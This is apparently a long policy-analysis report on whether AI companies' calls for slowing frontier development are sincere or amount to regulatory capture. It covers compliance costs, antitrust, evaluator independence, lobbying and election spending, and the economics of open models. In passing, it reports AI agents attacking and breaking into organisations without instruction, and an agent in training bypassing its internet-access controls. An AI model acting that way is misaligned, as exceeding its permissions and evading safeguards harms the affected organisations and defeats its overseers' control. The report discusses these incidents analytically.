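Regulation can favour large firms even if nobody designed it to, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year for tests, reports and lawyers, regardless of size. This takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. An exemption for small developers would remove that burden. Illinois SB 315, a state measure on frontier AI, has a threshold of $500 million, which this report treats as a limit on annual revenue.

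| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost if the law covers only firms above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 1% | Nothing |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest firm might well close without the exemption. The exemption means the law no longer applies to the kind of start-up people usually have in mind when they complain about capture.

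The exemption still leaves larger challengers exposed. A company whose revenue grows just past $500 million owes the full $5 million, which is 1% of its revenue but a fifth of its profit if its profit margin is 5%. A small AI team inside a large company may also lose the exemption if the law counts the parent's revenue, as California's SB 53 does. The parent can afford the money, but might decide that a model it gives away isn't worth the trouble.

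Delay can cost more than compliance. Sacks predicts that an approval system would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in a queue as people do at an American licensing office. If a company with revenue of $600 million a year had only one model to sell and had to wait three months to release it, the company would lose $150 million, which is 30 times the cost of the paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling last year's models while they waited. Kahn doesn't think this is a reason to have no rules. He grants that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

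Amodei responded to the charge of capture in a post on X in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a Californian law that he said completely exempts companies below its $500 million threshold. This slightly exaggerates the exemption. The law's heavier duties do fall only on the large companies, but smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

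A threshold based on computation could cover a different set of firms. According to Hot Air, a conservative commentary site hostile to Amodei, Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft bill that counted any model trained with 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. California and New York use 10²⁶, and Hot Air puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind the closed frontier, was trained with about 10²⁵. If Hot Air describes the draft correctly, and the draft had no exemption for low revenue, it would have covered developers who were still catching up. That would fit poorly with Amodei's account of his own proposals, and it would be a better argument that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture than anything in his essays.

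### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. AI has been speeding up the development of better AI since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He uses "pacing" to mean building AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training.

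He proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive details but not delete a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

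Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns from agreements to legislation. The essay has five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air both summarise:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangerous abilities, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
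3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be government employees or come from licensed private organisations.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would probably be exempt.
5. An agency would set levels of capability that a company could not pass until its safety and security measures were good enough. Amodei suggests no figures for these.

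Only frontier companies would have to comply. In passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that states should generally remain free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeyed the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking the kind of government protection Stigler described would normally ask for the opposite on both points. However, Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, which thezvi had complained about in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* before the second essay appeared.

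### The charge that pacing is a cartel

Sacks answered the first essay the next day. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should "go ahead". He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they didn't need anybody's permission, and that they should stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

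Sacks is right that a company may slow down by itself, and Anthropic did later postpone a training run. But a company that does so alone can expect its rivals to overtake it, so Amodei wants the others to slow down too. That takes either a law or an agreement, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a court could treat an agreement on pace as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Sacks wrote in the same post that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but that agreement could carry the same legal risk.

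The legal risk is real. Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver.

People disagree about how much the companies are asking for. Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Before the request, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued that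 policymakers already had the tools to permit safety work between laboratories. For example, the Justice Department can issue a letter saying whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, like the four consumers, from suing.

A waiver could let companies share test results and reports of accidents while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. It's much harder to set a similar limit on discussions of pace, because how fast companies improve their products is a large part of how they compete.

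The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how the companies might profit. Frontier developers spend enormous sums trying to stay ahead of one another, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for, which exposed any railway that secretly undercut the others. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that evaluators would serve a cartel, since any agreement, honest or not, needs some way to catch those who break it. Whether they would depends on what they look at and whom they tell. An evaluator who passed one company's release plans to another, for example, would help them collude.

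The article's claim that these companies aren't profitable is out of date for Anthropic, which had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter, according to Kahn.

A bigger problem for the cartel theory is that firms that restrict their output lose customers to competitors that haven't joined them. If the leaders stop for two months while a follower four months behind carries on at its usual speed, they lose half their lead. Amodei acknowledged this in his August post, writing that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models, which "helps challengers, including open-weights".

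That would work poorly as a cartel if nothing else held the followers back. But the most successful followers are Chinese, and Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, which could hold them back. *The New Indian Express* points out that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. Followers that reached one of the capability levels in the second essay would also have to meet the same safety requirements as the leaders, even if the leaders had not published their safety methods.

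So pacing alone would probably reduce Anthropic's lead, while the whole package might protect it. Someone who fears capture but takes the danger seriously could support the waiting period and scrutinise the details of the tests and thresholds much more closely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports another objection from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, who says that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. That would be a problem even if everyone running an AI company had good motives.

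### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei named METR, which investigated the July attack, as an example of a suitable embedded evaluator. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The evidence for this combines admitted facts with guesses about money.

The most widely read version comes from Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack. Bass (2026) claims that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the foundation Good Ventures. He also claims that Good Ventures dominates the funding of METR and similar groups, and that METR therefore cannot afford to hurt Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that the post drew nearly five million views and that Protos has not checked whether it is true.

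Moskovitz has confirmed part of this, saying that his Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation", but their value is less certain. Protos reports a *Forbes* estimate that the donated stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth at most $7.7 billion, so Bass seems to have taken the upper limit and added "more than". Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name, but it groups private investments together, so the shares could be among them.

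The link from the shares to METR is weaker. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR says it accepts no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. *The American Conservative* names one of them as Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which works closely with Good Ventures. It adds that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Neither article says how much of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy. METR announced $71 million in new funding over six months, but without a breakdown nobody can tell whether it could manage if it lost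 one donor. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" doesn't follow from these links.

The social ties are much better documented, because METR disclosed them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail accountants' independence rules. METR also depends on the companies for access to their models and large amounts of free use.

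These ties could bias METR in either direction. An evaluator protecting Anthropic's share price would want to find little risk, while one seeking more work and influence for evaluators would want to find a lot. Bass accuses METR of both motives, so his theory fits almost any report METR could write. According to thezvi, METR has so far questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

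Anthropic's arrangement with its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, involves a plainer conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for the work, $1 billion over five years according to *The American Conservative*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. At $200 million a year, Anthropic would provide only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but the evaluation team might depend completely on the contract.

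Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A law like the one in Amodei's second essay would fix that by preventing companies from dismissing their evaluators, but it would leave open who licensed and paid them. If the government chose METR, Sacks's allies could reasonably complain that people with friends at Anthropic were reading their secrets. Thezvi doubts that the companies give evaluators full access even now, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

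### What a motive can show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then a company warns about it. Suppose also that the company would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real. How much the warning should change the person's estimate depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real. If that probability is 30%, the warning triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, and the estimate should rise to 43%. If the company profits so much from fear that it would give the warning 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

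Showing that a company has a motive to warn of danger can make its warning worthless as evidence. But it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning, unless the company is more inclined to warn of false dangers than real ones. The same reasoning applies to reassurances from people who profit when the public is calm.

Evidence from someone with different interests is therefore very useful. Hugging Face, which signed the July letter, disclosed the attack on its own systems. OpenAI then admitted that its agents were probably responsible, although this was not in its interest during a debate about regulating it. Nobody has to trust Amodei to believe that AI agents broke into a real company without being told to. But his forecast of a swarm taking over the internet goes well beyond what happened in July and rests mainly on his judgement.

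Some of the evidence Amodei relies on is also unavailable to outsiders. Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and hardly anyone else does either. An evaluator whom both sides trust would have to examine the unreleased models and publish its findings before Sacks could rule out the danger or Amodei could show that he isn't exaggerating it.

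## What the companies' conduct shows about their motives

Outsiders have to infer a chief executive's motives from which laws his company supports and what it gives up. A company that warns of danger purely for profit should support rules that bind its rivals, resist rules that bind itself, and avoid any restraint that would do its business much harm. If it means its warnings, it should accept some losses and keep giving the same message even when that hurts its business.

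| What a company does | If it warns for profit | If it means the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Backs a rule that binds only its rivals | Likely | Unlikely, unless the rivals really are more dangerous |
| Backs a rule that binds every large developer | Possible, if rivals would find it harder to obey | Likely |
| Holds back a model that failed safety tests | Possible, if releasing it would bring lawsuits | Likely |
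| Repeats a warning that has already cost it money | Unlikely | Likely |
| Drops a safety promise that has become expensive | Likely | Possible, if it expects a less careful rival to take its place |

An act is weak evidence of a company's motives when either a sincere or a self-interested company might do it, and much of the companies' record consists of such acts. An executive can also sincerely fear AI and still persuade himself that the remedy that suits his company is best for everybody.

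### What the companies asked legislators for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told Congress that he wanted an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Five weeks later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to reconstruct what OpenAI had been asking for in Brussels.

The EU's draft AI Act placed strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be labelled high-risk by default. OpenAI asked them to scrap an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out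 the amendment, contained a similar exemption, and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so we can't tell how much of this was due to OpenAI.

The contrast with Altman's testimony is less damning than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT, and somebody can consistently want licences for future systems while thinking that GPT-3 needs none. It is also easy to defend OpenAI's request that developers be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. But in May 2023, the month of his testimony, Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. An official familiar with an earlier meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", which is odd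 for a company that wanted regulation.

California's SB 1047 is a better test, because it targeted the leading developers and the catastrophes they had warned about. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as versions of those models that cost over $10 million to fine-tune. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

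OpenAI opposed the bill, and accounts differ on whether Meta opposed it or raised concerns. Anthropic first asked for substantial changes. In August Wiener removed a proposed new regulator and the penalty of perjury, among other things. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. Musk supported the bill even though he owned xAI. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

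This record counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. LeCun had named Altman a year earlier as one of the people using fear to capture regulation, yet Altman's company, OpenAI, fought the most prominent safety bill in the country. Its opposition fits the prediction that a company will resist rules that bind it, so OpenAI's general calls for regulation deserve less credit than they got. Anthropic supported a law that would have bound its own future models, but only after legislators had softened it, and without much enthusiasm. Anthropic may have thought the first draft was clumsy, or it may have wanted to look responsible while accepting as few restrictions as possible. Its conduct is consistent with either motive.

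The bill's opponents had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, although an ordinary start-up could not have spent $100 million on training a model. Start-ups had more reason to worry that Meta might stop publishing its models for fear of liability, which would have hurt every start-up that built on them. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support, using a question with a warning that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. A think tank that favours regulation found roughly 59% to 70% support in three polls, using a description of the bill as requiring safety tests and liability for catastrophes. People who feared concentrated power disagreed about the bill, which Howard opposed and Buterin supported.

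Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025. OpenAI tried to write a rule itself. After Newsom vetoed a bill on chatbots and children in October 2025, the charity Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to restore the bill's protections. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two sides merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Several advocacy groups objected that the merged version would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors suspended the measure the next month and turned to the legislature with the help of a new coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and, as of April, was its only funder. Some of the children's groups invited to endorse the coalition's priorities did not know how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two left when they found out.

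It is hard to think of an innocent reason for keeping quiet about who was paying. This is the clearest case of strategic lobbying in OpenAI's record, but it concerned child safety, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI believes its warnings of catastrophe.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the American midterm elections. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to the tracker Citation Needed. The group denies wanting to prevent all regulation. Public First supports stricter rules. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

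| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Amodei, with Anthropic funding an affiliated non-profit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

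The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Using federal records, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. By then the public had turned against data centres, and open support from the AI industry had become a liability for candidates. Bores lost his primary in June.

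Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million by the end of January. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that their total giving over the election cycle was $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Anyone would expect investors in AI companies to spend money on keeping regulation light.

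Anthropic's money is harder to interpret. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit at the head of the network, but Anthropic (2026) says nobody may use these gifts to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that tax rules forbid such a non-profit from making campaigning its primary activity, usually taken to mean half or more of its spending. Anthropic's gifts could therefore still help the campaigns indirectly. Under the usual reading, spending $40 million on public education would let the group spend nearly as much of other donors' money on candidates, although Transformer thinks it may have to stay well below that limit. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic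 CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

The $40 million is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, which takes in that much in less than six hours at its annual rate of $65 billion. The politicians the money supported are better evidence of the company's motives. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel, who designed Colorado's AI law, and sent $3 million to a committee backing Wiener. Politicians with that record are likely to write rules that bind Anthropic. Citation Needed notes that critics still suspect the policies would benefit Anthropic's business, and a law with high thresholds and expensive tests could well both bind the company and benefit it.

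OpenAI's president, Brockman, and some of its employees funded opposing sides, so their donations don't show a single company motive. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, according to an analysis of federal filings cited by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Several researchers also gave $5,000 each to Guardrails, a committee that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Brockman had already given far more, $25 million, to Leading the Future. But NDTV Profit reports that after the Bores race he abandoned a plan to give another $25 million, amid "massive pushback" from employees.

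### A warning that may have backfired

The *Financial Times* tried to measure how often Anthropic and OpenAI talk about danger. It counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 by each company or its chief executive. Ars Technica reports that these made up five in every 1,000 words for Anthropic and Amodei, and 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

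The difference is large, but a count like this doesn't show whether a company is frightened or manipulative. It includes words about regulation, so a company can raise its total by attacking a proposed law as well as by supporting it. Long essays also affect the count a great deal. Amodei's January warning ran to 19,000 words, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). A low count could also mean that OpenAI says too little about real dangers.

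The *Financial Times* published its count soon after the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, when some technologists were saying that Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Officials gave a more specific reason. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that they treated findings by Amazon as proof of a national security threat, and that one called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything publicly known about the order is second-hand. One security researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. Another account, from a single source, mentions fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

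Officials who had heard for months that Mythos was dangerous may have been quicker to treat Amazon's findings as an emergency, though nobody has shown that they were.

Even if the warnings contributed to the June order, they would be evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic had expected them to hurt the company, since a cynical company can miscalculate. In January Amodei had little reason to expect such an order. By September he knew what the government could do to his company, but he kept warning, and in November he proposed giving the government power to block models. A profit motive has difficulty explaining this, because the June order had shown how much a government block could cost. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models.

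But Anthropic's message did change while the order was in force. When a government took drastic action over the danger of one of Anthropic's models, the company argued that the danger was small. It may have been right, and a company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that a particular order is unjustified.

The long-term effect could even help Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described American policy after the order as essentially a licensing regime with improvised rules, and mentioned reports that officials were working out voluntary standards with the leading laboratories. Companies that help write model release standards can make them easy for themselves to meet.

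The order also tested the consistency of Anthropic's accusers. LeCun, who has for years accused Amodei of fearmongering, still compared the order to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Sacks supported it, IAPP reports, eight months after accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers for its own benefit. He may have thought Amazon had found a real flaw, but in that case he was accepting a warning about an Anthropic model as grounds for severe government control.

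### Pauses, delays and a broken promise

OpenAI mentioned risk far less than Anthropic did in the *Financial Times* count, yet it appears to have stopped more of its own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The suspended training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started.

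A second pause, in September, went further. After an agent in training got round controls on its internet access, OpenAI said it would suspend all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

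These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably lost it sales, while Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. They count against the view that no AI company will ever give up anything for safety. They are weaker evidence of motive, because OpenAI may have been protecting the public, its business or both. It had already suffered a public disaster, and business customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. A pause before any accident would have been better evidence of sincerity.

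Anthropic also acted after an accident. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside companies and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Such a pause slows some kinds of learning while the rest of the training continues. Anthropic also postponed a training run after Amodei's September essay. Companies postpone runs for many reasons, including a shortage of chips, and outsiders can't easily estimate what the delay cost.

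Anthropic probably risked more when it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Department of War. Few companies would defy such a large customer for publicity, though the refusal did win Anthropic admirers. But Anthropic had also chosen to do military work in the first place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

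The most damaging item in Anthropic's record is that it withdrew a promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor covered the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

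Anthropic can defend the withdrawal by arguing that a company which stops alone will be overtaken, the same reasoning behind Amodei's later call for joint pacing. But a company interested only in profit could make the same argument. Competitors are close most of the time, so the exception could cover nearly every case in which the old promise would have mattered. When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, it could also have foreseen the competition it now gives as its reason for withdrawing it. The withdrawal is good evidence that Anthropic's voluntary commitments will not hold under commercial pressure, whatever its executives believe.

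Anthropic has not slowed its releases much either. It launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. This doesn't contradict his call for a joint slowdown, but it means Anthropic has mostly asked for restraint that it does not practise unilaterally.

Anthropic's stock market listing is mixed evidence about its motives. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to seem powerful and responsible, and shareholders will now press it to grow. But Anthropic also has more to lose by calling for government power to halt its products, as Amodei did in his November essay. Risk warnings in the share sale documents would be weak evidence, because every company has to list what might go wrong.

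### People with less to gain

Some prominent warnings about AI come from people who would not profit from them, which suggests that the warnings are not only a business strategy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known examples. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a professor in Montreal. Both signed a statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and both supported SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed.

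Researchers who warn of AI's dangers from outside the companies are only partly independent of the industry. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI, and its early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Hinton has invested in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing, and he gave up his stake in 2024 after critics pointed this out. Warnings also bring academics attention and research money.

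None of this seems large enough to explain their views. Someone with Hinton's reputation could have earned far more by staying quiet at Google. LeCun is just as eminent and thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated. He has kept that view since leaving Meta, although critics used to attribute it to his job there. The three prizewinners' disagreement is therefore probably honest. Their independence makes it reasonable to take the warnings seriously, though it can't settle which of them is right.

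Employees know more than academics about unreleased models, but they also own shares. The most prominent signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, add little independent evidence because they lead or help to lead AI companies. Willison names Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. A slowdown might reduce the value of ordinary employees' shares, or protect it if all the companies slowed down together and their employer kept its lead. People who join Anthropic also tend to be worried about AI before they arrive, so their signatures partly reflect whom it hires.

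Employees who contradict their employer are more persuasive. In September 2024 at least 113 current and former staff of leading AI companies, including people from OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting SB 1047, and the OpenAI researchers who gave money to Guardrails openly opposed their president's side. Daniel Kokotajlo went furthest. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although by his own account he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. He could be wrong about the danger, but it's very hard to argue that he was warning of it to make money.

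### Judging each company

Anthropic probably believes its warnings. It kept giving them after the June order, refused military uses at some risk, and has asked for powers that the government could use against it. Its choice of remedies is less trustworthy, because it dropped the promise that would have burdened it most and favours measures against distillation and chip sales that would weaken its competitors. A legislator could reasonably accept Anthropic's evidence of danger but have someone else draft the law.

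No single motive fits **OpenAI's** record. It asked for licences in Washington while seeking lighter duties in Brussels, opposed SB 1047, and paid for a children's coalition without making its role clear. Its president and some of its researchers funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Yet when its agents caused serious trouble, it stopped work and shelved a product. So far it has been more willing to restrain itself after an accident than to accept a law beforehand.

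**xAI** has the widest gap between words and conduct. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade and backed SB 1047, but he was suing OpenAI at the time, and the bill would have bound OpenAI too. xAI has since challenged a modest disclosure law in court. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade and lowered its rank from fourth to seventh. The institute has campaigned for stricter limits on AI, so its grades are not neutral, but xAI's court challenge is public record.

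Perrigo reported that Google and Microsoft lobbied for lighter regulatory obligations in Europe, but the rest of their record contains too little evidence to test their warnings. Meta has seldom warned of catastrophe, so its opposition to SB 1047 was at least consistent with its public statements.

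## Who gains from openness

The companies that signed the July letter accuse nobody of profiteering, but many of their supporters accuse Anthropic of it. It is fair to examine the signatories' financial interests too. They recommend that something valuable be free, and some of them would earn a lot from that.

### Free models and the goods people use with them

Economists call two goods *complements* when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, people buy more of them and need more ink. AI models and computing power are also complements, because a model is useless without a computer to run it.

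In his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. One of his examples was IBM, which was supporting open-source software while it was becoming a consultancy. A client that pays nothing for software has more to spend on consultants. IBM also signed the July letter.

Suppose ten businesses are each considering an AI system. It is worth $20,000 a year to the first, $40,000 to the second, and so on up to $200,000 to the tenth. A developer sells the model, and a cloud company sells the computing power. Each business buys the system if the two prices together are no more than the system is worth to it.

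| | Price of model | Price of computing | Buyers | Developer's revenue | Cloud company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $60,000 | $40,000 | 6 | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Free model | $0 | $40,000 | 9 | $0 | $360,000 |
| Free model, dearer computing | $0 | $100,000 | 6 | $0 | $600,000 |

When the model becomes free, three more businesses can afford the system and the cloud company's revenue rises by half. A cloud company without competitors could then raise its price to $100,000. Customers would pay what they paid before, and the cloud company would collect the developer's share as well as its own. A free model therefore helps customers only as far as the sellers of computing power compete. If they don't, it moves market power from the developer to those sellers.

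The example leaves out the cost of developing the model. A company that earns its money from a complement has a reason to pay that cost. This helps explain why Nvidia, which sells chips, and Alibaba, which sells cloud services, both publish models.

### What the signatories sell

**Nvidia** gains from almost any free model because the people who run it need chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic also need enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia has invested in both. If free models ruined their revenue, they would have to cut back the training runs that use the most hardware. When Huang shared the letter, he wrote that the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open ones (Raymond, 2026, *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*). He probably means it, since Nvidia does best when both kinds of developer keep buying. Nvidia is less keen on openness in its own business. It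 keeps much of CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, proprietary, which makes it harder for them to switch to another chipmaker.

**Cloud providers** can usually rent out an open model without paying its developer, although Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is meant to prevent this. When Meta released a large open model in October, Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) listed 11 services where developers could use or download it. The owners of all but OpenRouter signed the letter. But the three largest cloud companies also have financial interests in closed models. Google sells Gemini, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic.

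The letter also asks policymakers to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power. If governments paid for that, much of the money would go to Nvidia and the cloud providers.

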